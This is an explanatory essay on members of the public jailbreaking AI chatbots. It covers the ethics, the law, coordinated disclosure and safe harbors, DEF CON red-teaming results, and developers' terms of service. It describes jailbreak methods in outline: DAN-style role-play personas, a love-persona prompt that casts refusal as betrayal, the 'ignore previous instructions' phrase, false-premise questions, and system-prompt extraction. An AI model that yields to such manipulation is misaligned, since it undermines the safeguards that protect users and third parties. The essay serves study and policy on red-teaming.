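# Members of the public who jailbreak AI: ethics, law and company policy

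## What jailbreaking an AI model is, and who does it

Jailbreaking an AI model means prompting it in a way that gets past its safeguards, so that it produces output its developer meant to block. The word was first used for phones, when early iPhone owners "jailbroke" their devices to change the background image or install pirated software. It passed to chatbots in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and people began posting screenshots of answers that OpenAI had not wanted it to give. Unlike jailbreaking a phone, which took specialist knowledge, jailbreaking a chatbot can be done in plain English. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), a study based on interviews with 28 early practitioners, calls this the first time in history that hacking a computer required no particular knowledge of computing.

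The blocked output need not be dangerous. One person in a British survey was writing a book with a chatbot's help and, when it refused to help with a gory scene, tried to get the scene anyway. Published thrillers contain gorier scenes, but the attempt fits the definition of jailbreaking just as well as an attempt to extract instructions for a weapon. Two people can argue about jailbreaking at length while picturing these different cases.

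### Safeguards

The measures that stop a model from giving harmful help come in layers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes several in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after a reported jailbreak had led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers they classify as harmful, and reviews past use for patterns of misuse.

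Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. As a result, people with innocent questions are sometimes refused. It also means that a jailbreak can succeed without unblocking anything dangerous, if it only unblocks requests within the margin. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behavior, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in grading findings as minor, but the grades are still useful, because a reader who knows only that somebody jailbroke a model knows almost nothing about how much harm became possible.

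### Prompt injection, security flaws and altered models

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained about on his blog. Prompt injection is input crafted to make an AI system disregard its operator's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a company that uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The applicant has no direct access to the system, and the deception harms the recruiter. In a jailbreak, the user writes the prompt and also receives the forbidden answer.

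Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. A customer might override the instructions a shop has given its chatbot and get restricted output from it at the same time. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, allows for this in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where a jailbreak can be what the attacker injects.

The same taxonomy helps distinguish a jailbreak from a conventional security flaw. NIST sorts attackers' goals into four groups: disrupting a system for its other users, making it misperform, getting at private or proprietary information, and enabling misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on what the system may do. Jailbreaks belong in the last group. The novelist who gets a gory scene from a model exposes no one else's data. By contrast, a user who exploits a conventional flaw to read a stranger's conversations violates that person's privacy, and an engineer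 can look for the faulty code and repair it.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) observes that fixing a model may mean retraining it or redefining its purpose, and that it is often hard to say whether anyone has "exploited" a model, since everybody expects models to make some mistakes. The standard definition of a software vulnerability covers damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The paper proposes the word "flaw", which covers any unexpected behavior outside what the model's makers designed it for.

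The choice of word can affect whether a company accepts a report. Companies that invite outsiders to report ways into other users' accounts may refuse reports of jailbreaks under the same program. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) lists Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI among the developers that refuse them.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy and run it at home. They can then train the copy further until it stops refusing, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. This changes the model itself, whereas a jailbreak works through the prompt. On a private machine there is also no company server to intrude on and no account to close, though a license may still limit what the owner does. Some companies let customers fine-tune models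 that stay on the company's servers, and in those cases the customer's account and contract matter again.

### Who jailbreaks

The best figures come from the survey that included the novelist. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 and analyzed answers from the 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Over a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused to. Most had never had a request refused, but of the 351 who had, 231 (about two in three) had tried to get past a refusal. Their reasons were split almost evenly among entertainment, exploring the system's limits and getting specific information. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of this better than "jailbreaking" does.

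They may be right, but their question was broad. It covered attempts, successful or not, and would have included someone who only reworded a request. The answers also reveal little about malice, because someone seeking a drug recipe and someone seeking a medical fact could both have ticked "specific information".

Inie and colleagues studied a much smaller and more devoted group. In December 2022 and January 2023 they interviewed the people who were posting most about jailbreaking, including machine-learning engineers, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it out of curiosity and for fun. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems publicly. None said they wanted to do harm, but the researchers had recruited people who post where their peers can see, and they acknowledge that such people were unlikely to confess to a crime.

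So the evidence about harmful users has to come from other sources, and it is thinner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Such reports establish that these users exist, but not what share of jailbreakers they make up.

*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) lists the motives for jailbreaking as entertainment, security research, access to blocked content, and malice. Four imaginary people, who roughly match these motives, make the cases easier to tell apart.

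Hobbyists try to jailbreak each new model for fun and post the results, sometimes with the prompt. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of Inie's interviewees said. Another had collected jailbreaks in a blog post. A reader told him they wished he had never written it, because publicity would turn jailbreaking into a craze.

A parent wants to know whether a chatbot sold for children will discuss self-harm. She types what an unhappy twelve-year-old might type, then pushes harder to get past the chatbot's safeguards. Only the second step is a jailbreak, because if the chatbot gives a terrible answer to the plain question, its safeguards have failed without anyone getting around them. This happened to one of Inie's interviewees, who described some everyday problems while testing a counseling model and got a reply suggesting suicide.

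Unaffiliated researchers don't work at an AI company or a university. They put the same forbidden requests to several models, count how often each one complies, and report the results to the developers. To do this, they have to produce, or come close to producing, the output the developers want to prevent.

The fourth person wants a blackmail letter, the *Primer*'s example of a malicious jailbreak, and intends to send it. The novelist also wanted to use the forbidden output, so whether a user is dangerous depends on what he intends to use it for.

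### Three descriptions and five questions

People who disagree about jailbreaking tend to describe it in one of three ways. Some call it vandalism, saying that jailbreakers break safeguards that protect everyone, for sport, and show others how to do the same. Others call it consumer protection, saying that members of the public are checking whether a product does what its seller promises and don't need the seller's permission. Others call it red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws before someone who would do harm finds them.

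Whether a person counts as a red-teamer depends partly on the definition. NIST's refers to a "structured testing effort", which sounds like the researcher's work and not much like the hobbyist's. Inie and colleagues called their interviewees red-teamers because they probed limits, meant no harm, worked by hand, drew on a community that shared its finds, and worked a little like alchemists, mixing things together to see what happened. The hobbyist fits that description very well, but the blackmailer cannot, however skilled he is, because it requires an absence of malice.

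None of these descriptions settles what may happen to someone who jailbreaks a model. "Is that allowed?" combines five questions, and the parent's case helps separate them.

Her testing of the chatbot raises five separate questions. The first is whether it is morally wrong, which depends on her purpose, the risks she creates and who might suffer from them. The second is whether it breaks a contract. She accepted the chatbot's terms of service, which include a policy listing forbidden uses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave state flatly that probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, and a good motive does not by itself create an exception. The third is whether it is a civil wrong, meaning an injury to the company or anyone else that would let them sue her even without a contract. The fourth is whether it is a crime, which in the United States mainly concerns the Computer Fraud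 and Abuse Act (CFAA), the chief federal law against hacking. The fifth is whether the company will close her account, which it can do without going to court, even if every other question is settled in her favor.

Whether a jailbreak is wrong, illegal or a breach of contract are separate questions, and they are also separate from whether someone used the model's output to commit a crime. Blackmail is a crime whether the blackmailer wrote the letter himself or got it from a jailbroken model, so his guilt doesn't settle whether the jailbreak was itself an offense. Plenty of conduct also breaks a contract without being a crime or even wrong.

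### What AI borrowed from software security

The vocabulary for handling jailbreaks comes from decades of earlier disputes over similar questions between software companies and the outsiders who find holes in their products. Much of it goes back to November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris released a small program that spread by itself across the early internet. According to a source that Inie and colleagues quote, he wrote it "simply to see if it could be done". It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). Twelve days later, an official of DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and they reached an agreement that led to a permanent response team.

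DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team that December, with a coordination center at the institute, now called CERT/CC. DARPA reasoned that no single organization could keep enough expertise in-house to deal with threats to so many different kinds of computer. The center was to respond to emergencies and serve as a focal point for finding and repairing security vulnerabilities. The second job grew into coordinated disclosure.

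Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately first and publishing it after an agreed time for repair. Immediate publication would let attackers use the flaw before a fix exists, but people who depend on the product cannot protect themselves if the flaw is never published. CERT Coordination Center's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes gathering reports from finders, sharing them with those who need to know, and then telling the public about the flaw and its remedy. The center has done this work since 1988, often as a go-between. Some people call the practice "responsible" disclosure, but CERT Coordination Center's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* uses that term for cases where the finder sets the timetable and the vendor has to keep up. In coordinated disclosure, the two negotiate the timetable.

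A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. The name dates to October 1995, when the browser company Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" for users who found faults in a test version of Navigator 2.0, according to a wire story in the Cypherpunks mailing list's *netscape rewards bug finders* (1995). A news digest on the Bugtraq mailing list reported that the first person to identify a major security bug would get $1,000. For years, few companies offered bounties of their own. Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* dates their wider adoption to Mozilla's 2004 program, which paid $500 for a critical bug.

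To report a flaw privately, the finder has to trust the company a lot, because he is in effect telling it that he has been attacking its product. Cattell and colleagues describe coordinated disclosure as a shield for such people, because following the procedure demonstrates good faith and helps them avoid legal conflict. CyberScoop reported that by 2017 the US Justice Department had issued legal guidelines for organizations that wanted to set up a reporting process.

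A legal safe harbor makes that protection explicit by promising that the company will not sue people whose testing meets stated good-faith conditions. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so a prosecutor can still bring charges. Netscape's testers could run the browser on their own computers, but most chatbots run on the developer's servers, and testers need an account to use them. Under a technical safe harbor, the developer therefore promises not to suspend the accounts of good-faith testers, or to restore them on appeal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing safe harbors may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because the standard security channels often exclude them. Someone who reports a way to read strangers' chats may therefore have a written promise that the company won't sue, while the parent who reports how she got a children's chatbot to discuss self-harm has none.

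## 2022 and 2023: Hobbyists publish jailbreaks, and the arguments over whether it is wrong

The first jailbreaks to spread widely after ChatGPT's release were role-play prompts. The best known, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), told ChatGPT to play a character who was not bound by OpenAI's rules. *Interrogating AI* (2024), a study of playful posts about ChatGPT, counted 27 posts in which users tried to trick it, mostly to get around a restriction. In 14 of these, the user asked it more or less directly to drop the restrictions, often with DAN. One poster added a second character, Marvin, who complained sarcastically about the rules before breaking them.

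Ackles and Whitson (2026), in *Blind Compliance*, report that DAN worked at least 95% of the time in its early days. *Do Anything Now* (2023) grouped jailbreak prompts shared online into families and found that people were still posting prompts from one family 280 days after it first appeared in February 2023. By then many of those prompts may have stopped working, since the companies kept changing their models.

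One of the jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed that winter put the group at the center at "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". Its members swapped ideas the way improv actors do and were careful to credit one another. They also played games with fixed goals, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead, and one man challenged his friends and family to join in.

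Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, gave the prompts a home. Early in 2023 he set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where he posted prompts he had found on Reddit and elsewhere, along with his own. Visitors could add more, try them and vote on how well they worked. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, describes what he got out of it. Some of it sounds alarming, like directions for building weapons. But Albert also used jailbreaks to get imitations of Ernest Hemingway, which ChatGPT would write anyway, because he thought the jailbroken ones were terser. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. (It picked Gonzaga, wrongly.)

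In February 2023, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to print its hidden instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney. This was closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking. In NIST's scheme it belongs with attacks on proprietary information, because Liu obtained Microsoft's own text rather than a harmful answer. The attack harmed no other users but exposed a Microsoft secret, though that secret was how the company had told the chatbot to treat its customers.

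### OpenAI welcomes the testers and warns them

In April 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson said in Metz's story that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models and learns from how they use them. The spokesperson added that OpenAI would warn or suspend anyone who kept prompting for things its policies forbid, such as hateful content or malware, and might ban them. Around the same time Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts on Twitter and wrote, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." He said OpenAI was thinking about a bounty program or a network of red-teamers, and that he expected the stakes to rise a lot.

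The welcome to explore and the warning against repeatedly asking for forbidden things are compatible in principle but conflict in practice. Finding a limit usually takes many tries, and each failed try is another prompt for something forbidden. A hobbyist who took Brockman's post as an invitation might therefore be suspended for acting on it.

### DEF CON, August 2023

Four months later, the companies invited the public to test their models at DEF CON 31, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the event. In a White House statement, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied models.

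*More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organizers' announcement on Business Wire, reports that 2,244 people took part over two and a half days, including 220 community college students and others from groups that seldom get an early say in new technology. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could, without knowing whose model they were using. Participants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and independent judges awarded points. The top three won graphics processors worth about $4,500 each. The Stanford student who came first said that learning how these attacks work was important and also "just really fun".

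Many of the challenges did not require getting past a safeguard. In one, the goal was to get a wrong answer in mathematics, and in another, a description of a place that doesn't exist. In CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, an 11-year-old said he was proud of having broken "probably seven AI", one of which had given him detailed directions to an imaginary volcano. Other challenges were closer to jailbreaking, such as getting a model to excuse forced labor or reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep hidden.

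The results came out the following spring. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, judges accepted 76% of the submissions for faulty mathematics and 61% of those for invented geography. They accepted over half of the submissions that tried to extract hidden information, but only 20% of those that tried to get a model to excuse human rights violations. A well-known trick, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a false assumption worked best. One contestant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer. Qatar is not, but the chatbot accepted the claim and praised the country's ore.

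These percentages do not measure how often any product fails. Contestants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 2,702 results, presumably the ones they liked best, so the 76% measures how often judges agreed with contestants, not how often attempts worked. The models also differed a lot. Some developers supplied research models with little safety training, according to the organizers' report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The data did not show which answers came from which company.

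The judges didn't always agree on what counted as a failure, either. In one challenge, contestants had to make a model assert that some group of people is worth less than another. One got it to rank doctors above other professions. Some judges thought this was a harmless remark about medicine's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design of the challenges, thought the model had said that some people are worth more than others, since "who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly".

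### Why people do it

Both main studies of motives have gaps on the points a skeptic would most want to check. The British survey by Grosse and Ebert gave people only three reasons to choose from, and malice wasn't one of them. The researchers added the third, testing the chatbot's boundaries, only after volunteers in a trial run suggested it. People could also write in a reason, and two did. One was the novelist with the gory scene. The other "knew that it had interpreted my input incorrectly", and so was disputing the chatbot's mistake rather than seeking forbidden output. Women made up 42% of the sample but 26% of those who had tried to get past a refusal. Even so, when the researchers put gender, age and technical confidence into one statistical model, none of them predicted who would try.

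Inie and colleagues recorded nearly 27 hours of interviews with 28 people. They declined on principle to count opinions, so "most" in their statement that most jailbreakers did it for fun means only more than 14 interviewees. One of those who worried about harm wanted people to see that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. Others had less idealistic reasons. One hoped to be hired to jailbreak, and another had reached 100,000 people by having ChatGPT rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*.

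Professionals give a similar mixture of reasons. The academic red-teamers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said they wanted to make models safer and fill gaps in the research, but they also mentioned pressure from their organizations, and some had started with a competition. It would be odd, then, to hold a hobbyist's enjoyment against him, especially as the DEF CON winner also enjoyed himself and had the approval of eight companies.

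### The case for calling it vandalism

A vandal damages something that belongs to someone else, for no good reason. A jailbreaker uses a model on the developer's computers and knowingly breaks the developer's rules. The developer's staff then have to work out what happened and fix it. Other users may suffer too, because a developer who responds with stricter filters will turn away more innocent requests. *Moral Combat* (2026), a paper on a new jailbreak, warns of this harm to legitimate users. Anthropic accepted the same harm when it set a wide margin for Fable 5. On this view, the novelist can't finish her scene partly because hobbyists asked models for bomb instructions.

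Unlike paint on a wall, a jailbreak lasts only until the conversation ends, and the next customer gets the same unchanged model. One of Inie's interviewees said of getting something rude out of a private chatbot, "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?"

One objection to jailbreaking is that nobody does it alone for long. A single conversation changes nothing, but thousands of people trading prompts change what a company has to defend against. That is true, though it mainly counts against trading prompts. It also ignores the company's responsibility for how it responds. A company that learns of a weakness can fix it narrowly or clumsily, and if a clumsy fix causes extra refusals, much of the blame is the company's. The same fix would have caused the same refusals if an employee had found the weakness, and nobody would blame the employee for them.

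The remaining objection is that the user agreed to the developer's terms and then broke them, which is a small wrong even when it does no damage. How small depends on the rule and on what else the developer has said. Breaking a rule against malware is worse than getting around a refusal to describe a fictional wound, because the rule protects other people and the refusal protects hardly anyone. OpenAI also weakened the objection in 2023 by telling the same users that it wanted them to push its models' limits.

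Ackles and Whitson object instead to how the user treats the model, an objection that would apply even if no rule forbade jailbreaking and the output were harmless. They closely read one popular jailbreak that gives the model a persona in love with the user and presents refusal as a betrayal of the relationship. Drawing on research into domestic abuse, they argue that this re-enacts coercive control, the pattern by which an abuser takes over a partner's life. They also reject the hobbyists' claim to be liberating the model, arguing that it has no truer self to free and that the jailbreak imposes one more invented identity.

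The second point is persuasive and should embarrass anyone who talks about setting a chatbot free. It is harder to draw a moral judgment from the first. Ackles and Whitson don't claim that the model is conscious or suffers, and they make no claims about the intentions or character of the people who use such prompts. Without a victim, it isn't obvious why acting out an ugly relationship is worse than writing one in a novel. Doing it every night might coarsen a person, but a close reading of one prompt can't establish that, and many jailbreaks involve no such relationship.

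### The case for calling it consumer protection

Consumer magazines buy toasters and try to set them on fire. Civil-rights groups send a black applicant and a white one to ask about the same apartment and compare what the landlord tells them. Neither applicant means to rent it, and the landlord has not agreed to the test. Some researchers who wanted to run such tests on websites went to court over whether anti-hacking law forbids it. Most people approve of both the toaster tests and the apartment tests, because claims that sellers and landlords make about themselves aren't very credible unless somebody can check them. AI developers mostly test their models in private, and the DEF CON organizers complained that the makers therefore both define what a model can do and verify it.

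Members of the public also think of checks that engineers might not. Carlos Moreno, who runs an arts nonprofit in Tulsa, came to DEF CON worried that students would turn to chatbots because Oklahoma had restricted what schools could teach about race. CyberScoop reported that when he asked a model about William H. Murray, an important figure in the state's early history, it gave a flowery answer about Murray's support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing segregation laws. A German doctoral student found that models stated falsehoods more confidently in his language than in English. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) recommends public participation so that testing includes communities' own concerns.

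Both of them, however, got bad answers by asking ordinary questions, without jailbreaking anything. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes an earlier trial in which someone asked an image generator for "good nurses" and got pornography, which could just as easily have happened to a child. If plain questions uncover this much, a buyer may learn very little from an elaborate prompt that no normal customer would type. Chowdhury drew a similar lesson from the DEF CON results, suggesting that companies and their critics worry less about elaborate prompt hacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' existing false beliefs. Inie and colleagues add that someone who has spent twenty messages trying to get a model to say something vile is unlikely to be shocked when it does.

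One problem with this objection is that the line between contrived and ordinary prompts is less clear than it seems. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied 92 people who attempted jailbreaks. Many without technical training succeeded, though those who rated their own knowledge higher did better, and some novices came up with known strategies on their own. The DEF CON report found that the most successful attacks were hard to tell from normal use, and that people can unintentionally steer a model toward a false or biased answer by chatting about themselves.

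Second, the right test depends on which claim the buyer is checking. If a company says its chatbot suits children, the test should use what children type, including what a stubborn and unhappy child types on the tenth try. If it says its model won't help build a weapon even under pressure, the test should apply pressure, and the prompts can be as contrived as the tester likes. A jailbreak that took an expert a week is therefore good evidence about the second claim but little evidence about the first.

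### The case for calling it red-teaming

The companies themselves supply the best argument here. At DEF CON, Michael Sellitto, who worked on policy for Anthropic, told CyberScoop that a company can't red-team on a large scale with only its own staff. Anthropic had a large evaluation team, he said, but needed people with different backgrounds to try things from different angles. Some of Inie's interviewees worked on corporate red teams, and one admitted that when the team turned to chatbots, it started over and did what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing.

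Later events supported Sellitto, at least on numbers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US exercise in late 2024 that was open to any adult resident and drew 457 people. In a month-long contest reported by Gray Swan (2025), members of the public broke models 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts.

Those same figures support the main doubt about hobbyist red-teaming, that most of it repeats what someone already knows. The contest covered 22 models and 44 forbidden behaviors, or at most 968 combinations, so contestants succeeded at each one at least 64 times on average. These organized contests collected every result, but most of Inie's interviewees, working on their own, kept no orderly record of what they had tried, and the community's knowledge was scattered across screenshots. Weaknesses that went unrecorded were unlikely to reach anyone who could fix them.

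Even a famous jailbreak may go unfixed. Pliny, the pseudonymous jailbreaker in VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, said that to his knowledge none of his jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and that a few retries or changed words were enough to make them work again. His reputation could give him a reason to exaggerate, but nothing in the early history makes the claim implausible.

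Repeated reports of the same weakness help show how serious it is, since a weakness that one person in a thousand finds may be a fluke, but one that half of them find is a serious problem. The DEF CON organizers valued their data partly because it came from enough people to tell the difference. A finding can also be useful when no fix exists. One of Inie's interviewees published his results on prompt injection because "there are some applications that you shouldn't build", and a company has to know about an unfixed weakness before it can decide not to build on top of it.

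The failure to report is harder to excuse, and organizers took it seriously. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes how the next DEF CON event had people practice reporting flaws in a single model instead of hunting for one-off prompts against many. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), the 495 hackers who took part earned money only if they could show a panel from the model's developer that the model's public documentation needed correcting, which one startling answer would rarely do. Most hobbyists in 2023 fell well short of this standard. They did post their finds in public, where the developers' staff were reading, so many flaws reached the companies, though haphazardly.

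### What makes a particular jailbreak wrong

Each of the three descriptions fits some jailbreaks and not others, so we have to judge each case by its details. Suppose the blackmailer and a crime writer send a model the same prompt and get the same letter. The blackmailer has done wrong even before he sends it, because he means to use it on someone. The writer has done nothing wrong except perhaps break a rule. Intent therefore matters a great deal in judging the person, but it helps much less in judging the act, because either of them could use the letter and the developer, who sees only the prompt, can't tell them apart.

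Good intentions also don't justify producing some kinds of content. A sexual image of a real child wrongs that child as soon as it exists, so neither curiosity nor research makes it acceptable to produce one as a test. Sexual material about real adults who haven't agreed to it raises a similar objection. Ackles and Whitson report that a post advertising the jailbreak they studied showed off pornography that included rape scenes and public figures. Working instructions for a weapon wrong nobody merely by existing, but the tester is responsible for them once they are on his screen. Offensive text is much less serious. A doctoral student at DEF CON got a model to write Hitler a love song about the Holocaust. The song is revolting, but it showed what the model would do and hurt no one outside the room.

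The DEF CON contestants had the companies' consent, unlike a hobbyist who typed the same words at home a week later. That consent settles only the company's complaint about broken rules, because no developer can consent on behalf of the child in the picture or the target of the letter. A lack of consent doesn't always make a jailbreak wrong, either. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) defends people who use such prompts on suspected propaganda bots on social media to expose them as machines. It argues that this is a peaceful way to calm things down because it reveals a fake account without silencing anybody. The bot's operator hasn't agreed, but someone who secretly runs a propaganda bot has little standing to object. In practice, the user may be wrong and end up taunting a person, and the prompt may not work. The trick in the paper's title failed in all 580 attempts at DEF CON.

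Risk to other people probably matters most, which is why the "who cares" argument works for a private chat but not elsewhere. The interviewee who made that argument also described a website that wrote and illustrated stories for children. After he explained to someone how it could go wrong, that person tried it, and the site began producing pictures of people with their heads cut off, where children might see them. Riedl planted a false detail about himself on his own web page, and a day or two later Bing's chatbot repeated it to him as fact. The detail was a harmless joke, but a lie about someone else could have spread the same way.

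The hobbyist's conduct is therefore fairly easy to defend as long as he sticks to silly or rude output and keeps it private. He has broken a rule that the company partly encouraged him to break. His conduct is harder to defend as the content gets more dangerous, and harder still if he tries jailbreaks where strangers will see the results. Whether he may post a working prompt is a separate question, because the people who copy it may not be using it for fun.

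The unaffiliated researcher has better reasons but handles worse material, and more of it. She can reduce the danger by stopping as soon as a model begins to comply, since by then she knows the safeguard has failed and rarely needs the rest of the answer. If she recruits helpers, she owes them some care too. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) had people from stereotyped groups try to provoke discriminatory answers about themselves. The study counted each such answer as a success, so participants ended up treating insults to their own group as achievements. The work took a clear psychological toll on them, although most said they would do it again. A researcher who never tells anyone what she found also loses much of her justification for producing the material.

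The parent's case is the easiest to defend. She is testing the claim that matters to her family, on a product sold for children, and she is probably the only person who will read the answers. The company's objection to her pushing past a safeguard is weak, because a determined twelve-year-old would do the same. If the chatbot discusses self-harm, she will take it away from her child. But the other parents who bought it will find out only if she tells them or the company.

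## 2024: Terms of service, account bans and the proposal for a safe harbor

In 2023 OpenAI told hobbyists that it welcomed their experiments but might ban them for persisting. It could do both because everyone who opens an account accepts a contract that leaves decisions about bans to the company. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked the leading AI companies to give up some of that power over people who test their models in good faith (*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*).

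### What a user agrees to

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, a person accepts the contract just by using ChatGPT. The contract includes the usage policies, so anyone who breaks one of their rules also breaks the contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) works the same way.

Hardly anyone reads terms of service. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of five developers as they stood in November 2025, and cites earlier research showing that privacy policies have been getting longer and harder to read for more than twenty years. A user who did read the terms would also have to keep checking them for changes. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of a change that materially hurts its users, but any other change takes effect as soon as the company posts it.

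Some of the rules also apply to people who have never dealt with the company that wrote them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses a product built on Claude. The parent testing a children's chatbot may therefore be subject to it without knowing, if the seller uses Anthropic's model. She probably has no contract with Anthropic, since she accepted only the seller's terms. But the seller does have one, and may not want to lose its access to Claude because of her.

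### The rules against getting past safeguards

OpenAI's Terms of Use forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its *Services Agreement* has the same wording for businesses and developers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on November 20, also forbid "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", in a list that includes harassment and weapons development. Both phrases already appeared in a copy of the policies printed in October 2025.

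"Unsolicited safety testing" covers more than jailbreaking. The parent's plain questions don't bypass any safeguards, but she is still running a safety test that nobody requested. OpenAI doesn't define the phrase. Because it appears in a list of things people may not use OpenAI's services for, it could also mean using ChatGPT to test somebody else's system. The same document allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", though in a passage about training other models. Testers could therefore disagree about whether they need permission, depending on how cautious they are.

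OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners, case by case, and may require written terms. Its example is work for national security, intelligence and police agencies, not use by private individuals.

Anthropic's policy bars users from intentionally bypassing guardrails, including by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so testers have to ask first. The policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic also runs verification programs in cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which people can apply for adjusted safeguards. These suit a biologist whose legitimate questions keep triggering a classifier, which is different from having permission to attack the classifier.

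Anthropic also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which would seem to cover the jailbreak that Ackles and Whitson likened to domestic abuse. Its consumer terms forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". That wording would allow Anthropic to act against a researcher who publishes an accurate but embarrassing result, though it may never have meant to use the rule that way.

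The company that makes Grok, long known as xAI, now contracts under the name SpaceXSI. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on October 27, refer to a separate policy for the list of forbidden uses and don't cover Grok inside the social network X, where X's own terms apply. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, X's 2026 terms count attempts to get past the platform's controls by "jailbreaking" as misuse, wording absent from the comparable list in the 2024 terms.

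Davidson and colleagues had particular trouble working out Google's rules. Google seemed to have one general policy for its generative AI products and no separate one for its chatbot, Gemini. All five developers they studied had rules against abusing the platform, which often covered breaching guardrails. Meta was not among the five, but Longpre and colleagues had found in 2024 that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all prohibited jailbreaking in their terms. Meta also published the weights of its Llama 2 model, but under the license, people who used the model's output in an intellectual-property lawsuit would lose the right to use the model.

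The companies also disagree about what to block. Of the five that Davidson and colleagues compared, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google had rules against sexually explicit content, while OpenAI and xAI had no such category. SpaceXSI warns its users that suggestive or coarse prompts may produce "sexual situations, or violence". A novelist might have to jailbreak one chatbot to get a scene that another will write on request.

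### From a flag to an appeal

Enforcement usually starts with software. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a combination of automated systems and human reviewers, and OpenAI described a similar mix for GPT-4. The only consequence of a flag may be a blocked answer. Innocent questions are sometimes blocked, and Anthropic tells users that a block does not in itself mean they have broken the policy.

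Under its consumer terms, Anthropic may train its models on conversations it has flagged for safety review, even when the user has opted out of training. So a hobbyist whose jailbreak is flagged may help the company fix the weakness he found, even if he never reports it.

The company then decides what to do about the account. Anthropic may warn the user, or slow, limit, suspend or end his access, but it doesn't promise to start with the mildest option. ConductAtlas notes that the November 2026 version added the warning. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists what the company takes into account, such as how serious the violation was and whether the user had done it before. OpenAI says it "may" tell the user its reasons. SpaceXSI reserves the right to close an account without notice if it decides, at its sole discretion, that the user broke a rule.

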